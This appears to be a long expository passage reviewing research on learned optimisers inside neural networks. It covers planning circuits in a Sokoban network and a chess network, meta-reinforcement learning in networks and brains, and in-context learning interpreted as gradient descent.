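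Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, can bring together useful parts that evolved in separate lineages. It can also break up combinations that work. Hinton and Nowlan argued that this was a major obstacle to evolution without learning, because the offspring of an individual with all the correct genes would usually not inherit the full set. But Fontanari and Santos report that when correct genes are common enough at the start, the full set quickly takes over the population once it appears, despite recombination.

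Selection also benefits from chance. Through genetic drift, neutral or slightly harmful variants can become common by luck, and they may prove useful in combination with later mutations. Gradient descent has a rough equivalent, because each step uses a different batch of examples and so doesn't follow the overall slope exactly. There is no general rule for which process crosses a gap more easily. A commenter on *Selection for selectability* points out that even evolutionary algorithms behave very differently from one another.

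The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that these differences make inner optimisers much less likely under gradient descent:

1. An optimisation algorithm is a loop that produces candidates, evaluates them and repeats.
2. Genes, and the structures they build, act again and again during a lifetime. One mutation can therefore add a structure that runs as a loop.
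3. In most neural networks, each weight acts only once as an input passes through. Every round of the loop needs its own weights at a different depth in the network.
4. Gradient descent calculates the change to each weight as if the others stayed the same. It would take a large coincidence for these changes to produce many matching rounds.

If this is right, it also weakens the compression argument, because a search procedure that is short in a programming language would not be short in a network without loops.

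The essay includes doubts about its own argument that arose before it was finished. Other researchers had found that training simplified transformers on certain problems produced something like gradient descent inside the network (proofs that training can find such learners are covered later). The essay at first concedes that genes apparently lack the supposed advantage. It then partly reinstates the argument, because a result about one-layer networks and very particular problems doesn't show that looping algorithms are generally easy to find. It also concedes having overlooked that gradient descent changes many weights in each update, which may let it build algorithms whose separate steps are not useful alone.

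The fourth premise seems the weakest. A single round of search that slightly improves a candidate answer can already lower the loss, and training can then strengthen that round and add another, so the rounds don't all have to appear together. The third premise is a better objection because search needs more weights when each round has its own, but how much this matters depends on the network's architecture.

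### How architecture makes search easier to reach

Hubinger and colleagues expect a network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its units, to strongly affect whether training finds an inner optimiser. At one extreme, a system that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an inner optimiser, however long it trains, because it cannot represent a search.

A larger network can represent more algorithms, so the designs that training can reach are more likely to include a search procedure. But a larger network may also have less need for search. Hubinger and colleagues note that when a network has limited room, training favours compressed policies that get the most performance out of it. A very large network has more room for heuristics.

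Recurrence has a clearer effect. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, feeding the results of each round into the next. Suppose one round of search takes 10,000 weights and a good plan takes 20 rounds. A network without recurrence needs 200,000 weights, while a recurrent one needs 10,000. Recurrence also makes training easier to coordinate, because the slope for a shared weight adds up its effects in every round, and changing that weight alters all 20 rounds at once. The Sokoban networks that learned to plan are recurrent. Language models get a similar benefit when they write out their reasoning.

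Memory lets a network keep its best candidate so far while it examines another. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network which also kept information from one task to the next could learn over the longer term. With such a memory, even crude trial and error could be useful early in training, and more elaborate search could develop from it.

The training data can provide intermediate stages too. People often choose by comparing options, so a system that predicts human behaviour may need to represent that process. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could then use the same mechanism to make its own choices. In that case, a network trained on human writing could acquire many parts of a planner because each one improved its predictions.

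## Game-playing networks that learned to plan

Researchers have looked for learned planners inside networks that play games, where they can check a plan against the rules. The best-studied example is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Researchers have traced much of its planning procedure to individual weights. The main evidence from a larger network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine.

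### A network with no built-in planner

Sokoban players can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes in a 10 × 10 grid, including the outer walls. The networks learned only from their score. They gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box they pushed onto a target, and lost 1 for each box they pushed off a target and 0.01 for every step.

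The most successful design has three layers, each of which processes the whole grid. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in sequence, and carries its internal state over to the next move. The layers use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every square. This design gives the network a spatial memory and some time to compute, but nothing in it resembles a tree of possible moves.

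The network has 2,042,376 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of the test levels. A more conventional network with 52.6 million adjustable numbers solved 96%, and three networks with built-in planning-like structures solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. The network met all three expectations. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. To give it more time, the experimenters blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it processed the same position repeatedly. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

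Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a similar network with 1.29 million adjustable numbers and studied what the extra time does in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Six idle steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. It could solve some levels only with those steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the rest of the level impossible.

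The network also gains time to compute without any help. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of them in the first few steps. On a harder set of levels, the network's plan (read off with the method described below) grew by about 2.0 squares per step during loops and 1.4 at comparable moments outside them. Giving the network six idle steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. After retraining with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, the network replaced many of the loops with standing still. Most of the looping therefore seems to be a learned way to get more time to compute, though some of it may be accidental.

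### Reading a plan from a network's activity

Behaviour alone can't show that a network plans, so researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about the network's future moves for each square of a Sokoban level. One was the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

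Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and read only the activity at one square. It did far better than a probe given the board itself, so the network must have computed most of this information before the probe read it. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. In some levels, the plan started with an obvious but impossible route and then switched to a longer one that worked. In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

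However, a probe can find information that a network holds but never uses. To check for this, researchers change the network's activity and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues used 200 simple levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They changed the network's activity by adding the probes' pattern for the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the network followed the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% when they used patterns from random probes.

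Changing the plan is harder in difficult levels. On a standard set of hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Some directions would have ruined the level, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. For the player's direction, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. This would make sense if the plan consists mainly of routes for the boxes and the network works out the player's movements from them.

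### How the network builds a plan

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read the plan without probes. The network's internal state consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, the numbers represent future moves. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the player will push a box on that square to the right.

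Twenty of the path channels concern boxes, ten concern the player and 29 combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network store two pushes from the same square in different directions, one for now and one for later. Of the other 37 channels, eight represent the next move, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, and 21 have no clear meaning.

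The network builds a path in four ways:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels respond to the picture of the level and switch on short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Separate kernels handle straight lines and turns. The straight ones are stronger, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
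3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extending kernels carry these back along the path and weaken it, which lets another path grow.
4. **Competing.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest.

The extending kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so they amount to part of a model of the game.

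### A small level by hand

This level has outer walls on all four sides:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | player | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

The solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. The simplified trace below has one box channel for each direction, and paths grow by one square per round. "Down at B2" means a high number at B2 in the down channel.

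1. **Start.** The network switches on down and right at B2, because the box could leave in either direction. It also switches on right at C4, because a push from there would put the box on the target. A downward push onto the target would have to start from D3, which is a wall, so down at D3 is negative.
2. **First extension.** The paths from the box grow to down at B3 and right at C2. The path from the target grows backwards to right at B4.
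3. **The paths meet.** A box can get to B4 by a downward push from B3, so a turn kernel strengthens down at B3, which is already on. There is now an unbroken route from box to target. The other path has reached D2, where a push right or down would run into a wall.
4. **Pruning.** Negative numbers spread back from D2 to C2 and then B2, weakening the path to the right.
5. **Competition.** Down is now stronger than right at B2 and suppresses it. At B4, right wins because another push down would hit the outer wall.

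The remaining plan is to push the box down at B2 and B3, then right at B4 and C4. Another set of kernels turns these pushes into player moves by copying each one to the square behind the box. The player, already above the box, pushes it down twice and ends on B3. The player then walks left to A3 and down to A4, and pushes the box right twice.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and found that the route with slightly stronger activation in the network suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When they removed the kernels that connect the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

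### Tests of the mechanism

A description like this could be plausible but wrong about what the channels do. Researchers can check it by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the damage. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute the channel from the current picture. This removes long-term memory and leaves short-term calculation mostly intact.

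Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues also tried random sets of 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. Long-term planning therefore depends mostly on the path channels and somewhat on the others.

The researchers also edited the channels to make the network take a different move from the one it was about to take. They compared the results with the best figures for the earlier probes:

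| What the researchers edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Activity found by the earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| Activity found by the earlier player probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning because they belong to channels that come just before the output. The score for box paths is better evidence, since those channels store the longer plan. Taufeeque and colleagues say the score for player paths is lower because those channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

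The researchers tested pruning by making the negative numbers at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped a path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% of cases in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative numbers have other uses in those channels, such as in the competition between directions.

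The procedure does not seem to be an accident of one training run. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed long-term and short-term path channels and similar extending kernels. Most also showed the expected pattern of competition. But all five have the same architecture and play the same game. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of Sokoban network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, though in much less detail.

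The explanation also does not cover how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Nor does it cover why moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan.

### Larger levels

The part of the network that builds plans can run on a grid of any size, because it applies the same kernels everywhere. The final part, which turns the plan into a move, accepts only a 10 × 10 grid. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that final part with simple probes and tested the network on an existing collection of levels. It solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 221 of the 486 that were no larger than its training levels. It solved a simple but long zigzag level on grids up to 15 × 15, but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much computing time it had.

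The later analysis of the kernels explains this failure. The numbers in the path channels shrink as a path gets longer, and in large levels the plan fades out after 10 to 15 squares. Training never corrected this, because the training levels had no need for longer stretches. By multiplying the weights that maintain the internal state by a constant, Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a winding level of 40 × 40. (For the 40 × 40 level, the main text gives a factor of 1.4, while the appendix gives 1.2 and shows a plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

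This success is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism, since they used their account of it to predict which weights to change. It also suggests that the network learned a fairly general method whose range was limited by its training. The method did not work on large levels without help, and a stronger boost made the network's activity chaotic.

### When planning appears during training

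Planning appears early in training. Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million steps and saved a copy after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies with more accurate plans also gained more from extra thinking time. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tracked the weights behind the competition between paths. These weights stayed close to zero for the first 10 million steps. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the 2 billion steps in training, each direction reinforced itself and inhibited the others. The rest of training only strengthened this pattern.

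At least for this architecture and game, gradient descent could reach the parts of a planner without a long search. But the measurements don't show whether each part improved the score when it first appeared, so it's unclear whether the path to the planner was smooth.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program that people wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied the network that proposes moves. This network has 109 million weights and 15 layers. It chooses a move in a single pass, yet still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer that keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can more easily see where it stores information.

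In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn separately. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions, copied the activity at one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move reduced the log-odds by an average amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the less relevant squares averaged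 less than a third of that amount.

Two further experiments support this result. Transformers use attention heads to move information between positions, and one of Leela's heads often moves information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting this link, one number out of about 1.5 million, had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. In the other experiment, a probe identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

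Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose an unusual sample of puzzles. They started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary positions. They also followed only the best line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the destination of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The seventh move was only faintly detectable and seems to be near the network's limit. The attention head that links the third move to the first also appears to link the fifth move to the first, which suggests the mechanism works at more than one distance.

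How well this works depends on the type of puzzle. The same head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially if checkmate follows. Another head seems to play a similar role in longer lines that don't end in checkmate. When all three moves in a short puzzle go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

Cruz also looked for evidence that Leela compares alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two first moves. Patching the destination of one first move made the network more likely to choose the other. Patching the third move in one line often had the same effect, so the choice seems to depend partly on what each first move would make possible later. However, Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

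In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network by breaking its computation into thousands of simpler features and tracing those that affected each candidate move. The network processes different candidates largely in parallel. This is consistent with the network comparing moves, but it might still score each one by rules of thumb. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate immediately, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues trace the error to features that give too much weight to defence.

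### When look-ahead does not determine the move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that errors like this are common. They used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activity into the network's output stage to see which move the network would output at that point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final output did not. By comparison, the network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria.

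In 45.6% of these failures, the correct line ends in checkmate. The look-ahead seemed to work normally, since patching, attention and probes gave much the same results as in solved puzzles, although interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The later layers seem to be responsible for the failures, because they increasingly favour safe play. About 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

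Finding an algorithm inside a network may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because a network can look ahead correctly and still act on a rule of thumb that usually works. The evidence that plans guide behaviour is stronger for Sokoban, where erasing or editing the stored plan greatly changes what the network does. Some edits still fail, particularly those that would push a box into a position that makes the level unsolvable.

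### Do these networks count as inner optimisers?

Researchers who worked on the Sokoban network have described it differently. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post announcing a copy of the network released for others to study, calls it a mesa-optimizer. In the accompanying paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the thinking time that a level required did not match the work done by a standard search program. The later paper, which identified the competition between paths, describes the network as a mesa-optimizer that pursues a goal through planning.

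The later conclusion seems reasonable if comparing parts of plans is enough. The network represents several possible routes at once, weakens those that run into obstacles and selects the strongest. But it compares directions square by square and has no known step that scores complete plans. This process is closer to selection inside a controller than to anything a thermostat does, though it is less orderly than a conventional chess program's search.

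Whether the network has an explicit objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels act as a rough measure of value, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. These numbers do not reflect the training score's penalty of 0.1 per step. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first. When the researchers started it with two partly built routes that each needed two more squares, it chose the route of length 13 over the one of length 7. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. The objective is therefore partly in the stored numbers and partly in the speed at which paths grow, with no separate component that someone could read or replace.

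The case for Leela is weaker. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, which is a fairly explicit measure of success. In 97% of the puzzles where a correct move was lost, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move. But getting those ratings requires running the network again on each new position, as the external search program does. Nobody has shown that the network makes an equivalent comparison within a single pass. It is also unknown how well its look-ahead would carry over to different rules, a question Cruz suggests for future work.

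The two networks also learned from different signals. Leela learned to imitate a search program's choices, while the Sokoban network learned only from a score. The Sokoban network is therefore better evidence that gradient descent can produce a planner without one to copy. Leela's layers do not share weights, so it is evidence that look-ahead can develop without recurrence.

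## Networks that learned a learning algorithm

The Sokoban and chess networks plan in games whose rules never change. Gradient descent can also produce networks whose fixed weights encode a learning algorithm, such as Lange and Sprekeler's bandit networks. In November 2016, two research groups published the method for training such networks.

### Learning from reward with frozen weights

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks on long series of related tasks. The procedure is roughly the same in both papers:

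1. The experimenters draw a task at random, such as a set of slot machines with unknown odds, and clear the network's internal state.
2. The network acts on that task many times. At each step its input includes its previous action and the reward it received, and its internal state carries over to the next step.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per task.
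4. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks.

The networks learn to explore without a programmed rule for it. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective implicitly requires exploration, because a network that quickly learns how a task works gets more reward over the rest of it. The network does need its reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input, the network did no better than chance.

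Duan and colleagues compared their network with human-designed algorithms for slot-machine ("bandit") problems. UCB1 adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms it has rarely tried. Thompson sampling samples a value for each arm from a probability distribution based on the rewards so far, then pulls the arm with the highest value. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it, and is optimal in one version of the problem. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 problems.

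| Problem | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 10 pulls | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matched or slightly beat the designed algorithms on short problems, partly because most of those algorithms are meant to perform well in the very long run. It fell behind on the longest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it then did as well as that method. The network could therefore represent a better learning algorithm than the one it had learned, but the outer optimiser had failed to find it.

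A learned algorithm is also suited to the kind of tasks it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms whose chances of paying out always added up to 1, so that pulling either arm gave information about both. These networks did better on such pairs than networks trained on unrelated arms, but worse on unrelated arms.

In another of their tasks, nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and an eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1. The exact reward from the eleventh arm revealed which arm gave 5. With five pulls, starting with the eleventh arm yields an average of 0.55 from that pull and then 20 from four pulls of the best arm. Trying the ten ordinary arms one by one until the best turns up yields an average total of 11. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then go straight to the best one, giving up some immediate reward for information.

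The inner algorithm can also be of a different type from the outer one. Wang and colleagues used a two-stage task in which one action leads to room A 75% of the time and the other leads to room B 75% of the time. One room usually gives a reward and the other usually doesn't. Sometimes the network chooses the action that favours B, lands in A by chance and gets a reward. Simple trial and error would then repeat the action, but someone who knows how the task works would switch to the action that favours A. The trained network switched, although the algorithm that trained it uses no model of the task. This pattern has other possible explanations, as Wang and colleagues note, so it is weaker evidence of planning than the edited plans in the Sokoban networks.

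### A proposal about the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) propose in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the brain contains a learner of this kind. Their argument has three premises. First, the prefrontal cortex and some deeper structures connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about actions and rewards. Second, the chemical dopamine signals when a reward is better or worse than expected, and this signal slowly adjusts the network's connections. Third, animals face series of related tasks. If all three hold, dopamine should train the prefrontal cortex to run a second, faster learning algorithm in its activity.

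Simulations of the proposal reproduced several findings from neuroscience. In one experiment, people learned faster from each outcome when the odds were changing quickly. The simulated network did the same with frozen weights, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the odds were. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 that the outer algorithm had used to train it.

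The proposal also offers an explanation for a 1940s experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Monkeys repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and then got a new pair. After enough pairs, they guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from then on. The 2016 networks learned to do this with pictures they had never seen, but only 43% of training runs with the better of two designs reached top performance.

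Experiments on animals provide more direct tests. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) trained mice to choose between two water spouts whose chances of reward changed every 60 to 80 trials. In five of the mice, the researchers used light to block an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their connections. They blocked it in one part of the prefrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, over 30 sessions. These mice were slower than control mice to learn a good strategy. But when the researchers blocked the enzyme in mice that were already experts, the mice still learned from trial to trial which spout was better. These results match the proposal that slow changes in connections build a fast learner, which then runs on neural activity. The experiment blocked only one type of change in one region, so other changes in connections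 could still contribute to the fast learning.

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of four rats that were learning a rule about food. The chance of a reward at a site fell by 80% if the rat stayed in the same area, and recovered when the rat went to another. Early in training, activity related to the value of leaving moved in opposite directions after a reward and after no reward. Later it moved towards leaving in both cases, which makes sense if the rats knew that rewards in the area were running out. The way the network updated its estimates had changed as the rats learned the rule, but the recordings don't show what caused the change.

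If the proposal is right, the brain has an extra level of optimisation. Natural selection produced the dopamine system, the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex, and the prefrontal cortex learns the task at hand.

### How attention can carry out gradient descent

Language models also learn without changing their weights. A model often does better on a new case of a task when its input includes a few examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. Most language models are transformers, which use attention instead of the kind of recurrent state that Duan and colleagues used.

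A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, learned weights turn each list into three others, called a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer scores each available token by multiplying the first token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Standard attention then uses a function called softmax to convert the scores to positive shares that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. Linear attention leaves out softmax and multiplies the values by the raw scores.

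von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one layer of linear attention can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent. The simplest case has examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a model with one weight, which predicts y = wx. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. If η is the step size, one step of gradient descent changes the weight by

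Δw = η × Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

If the weight starts at 0, it becomes η × Σ yᵢxᵢ after the step. The prediction for a new input q is this weight times q, which can be rearranged as

prediction = Σ (ηyᵢ) × (xᵢq)

This is linear attention in which xᵢ is the key, ηyᵢ is the value and q is the query. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.2 and the new input is 3.

- **Gradient descent.** The sum of yᵢxᵢ is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. The weight moves from 0 to 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.
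- **Attention.** The keys are 1 and 2, so the scores for the query 3 are 3 and 6. The values are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The output is 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.

(Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so a step size of 0.4 gives the same answer in their setup.) The attention layer computes the prediction of a model with a weight of 2 directly from the examples, without storing that weight.

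One step was enough because a step size of 0.2 happens to suit these two examples. With (1, 2) and (3, 6), the correct weight is still 2, but the same step size gives a weight of 4 and a prediction of 12. The step size is built into the layer's weights, so training can only find one that works well on average.

### What trained networks matched

The calculation shows that attention can carry out gradient descent, but not that training will produce a layer that does. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems. Each problem had ten examples, in which a random linear rule connected ten input numbers to one output. They then compared the trained layer with a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform one step of gradient descent with the best step size.

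The two layers had the same loss, and their predictions responded almost identically to small changes in the input. Averaging their weights, after a simple correction for scale, did not increase the loss. Both layers also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. This shared failure is good evidence that the trained layer had learned the same algorithm as the other, because two different methods that agree on familiar problems would probably make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

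Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which makes the problem easier to solve. For a network with five separate layers, the behaviour matched almost perfectly, but averaging the weights no longer worked. Networks with softmax also behaved similarly after small changes to their design, though the match was worse.

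In these tests, each token contained both an input and its correct output, whereas in text they would come one after the other. With the input and output in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent, not two. The first layer seemed to copy neighbouring tokens together, which left only the second to do the learning.

These networks had trained directly on regression problems with examples. Language models train on predicting the next token, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest ones, a hidden rule multiplies each item by a fixed matrix to produce the next. The inner objective that the researchers proposed is the squared error that a temporary linear model would make on the items so far:

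L(Φ) = ½ × Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

Here sₜ is an item in the sequence and Φ is the matrix of the temporary model. A single linear attention layer learned to carry out, almost exactly, one step of gradient descent on this objective. In six-layer linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a formula with only 16 parameters.

The account also fitted standard transformers with softmax, although less directly. A probe could predict the next item more accurately from later layers, and when the network had seen more of the sequence. Networks with three and seven layers improved over a sequence in almost the same way as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks, so the tuning alone does not explain the match.

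### When training leads to gradient descent

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked under what conditions training must arrive at this algorithm. They studied one linear attention layer that predicts the next item in a sequence. Each item is a list of numbers, and a hidden rule multiplies each number by its own factor to give the next item. The factors are complex numbers of size 1, so each number rotates in the complex plane without changing size.

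The theorem restricts how the first item can vary between sequences. If any one of its numbers is multiplied by any powers of up to three of the others, the product must average zero over all sequences. Some other averages must also be finite. The numbers meet this condition if, for example, they are independent draws from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under this condition and from a particular type of starting weights, training converges to a network that performs one step of gradient descent on the squared error so far. The step starts from a model with all its weights at zero.

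The proof works by reducing the problem to two numbers:

1. The condition makes the slope of the loss zero for all the relevant weights except those on the diagonals of two matrices.
2. All the diagonal weights in one matrix stay equal to a single number a, and those in the other stay equal to b.
3. The loss then depends only on the product ab, which sets the step size of the inner gradient descent. From the permitted starting weights, training always reaches the best value of ab.

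This inner optimiser can still perform poorly. If the first item comes from a normal distribution, the layer's predictions average only a fifth of the true value, even on very long sequences. In long sequences, the layer multiplies the correct prediction for each number by ab × x², where x is that number's starting value. Large starting values contribute most to the loss, so training makes ab too small for typical ones. The loss is lowest when ab equals the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶. For a normal distribution with a variance of 1, this is 3/15, or 1/5, and x² averages 1, so ab × x² averages 1/5. The layer succeeds if each first item has only one non-zero number and that number always has the same size, because a single step size is then right for every sequence.

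Training does not always lead to ordinary gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues prove that a single linear layer trained on simple sequences doesn't learn it if every sequence starts with a list of ones, unless the layer's matrices are forced to stay diagonal. In their simulations, the layer seemed to learn a version of gradient descent that rescales its steps differently in different directions. Because the theorem covers only this simple case, it doesn't settle what a large language model learns.

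### Whether large language models learn this way

Dai and colleagues (2023) made the strongest claim about language models. They argued that examples in the input change a model's internal activity much as fine-tuning on those examples would, and they tested ordinary transformers on real language tasks. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the same type of model, with 1.3 billion weights, and found several problems.

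One problem was that Dai and colleagues had rescaled the activity before comparing the changes. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes could then score 0.25 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction. Another problem was the lack of a comparison with untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in their input. Without the rescaling, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five tasks, and a completely untrained one scored between 0.04 and 0.18. The result was less clear on a second measure, which compared changes in attention scores, because the trained model scored higher than both untrained versions on three of the five tasks.

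Fine-tuning also differs structurally from in-context learning because it changes each layer according to errors backpropagated through later layers. When a model processes examples in its input, each layer can use information only from earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues tried a form of gradient descent without this backward flow. It resembled in-context learning more closely on both corrected measures, but the average scores were still only 0.17 and 0.34.

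This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the whole model. It is much less relevant to the claim in both papers by von Oswald and colleagues that the network fits a small temporary model inside its activity. Deutch and colleagues say that the two claims are very different and that a looser correspondence could hold.

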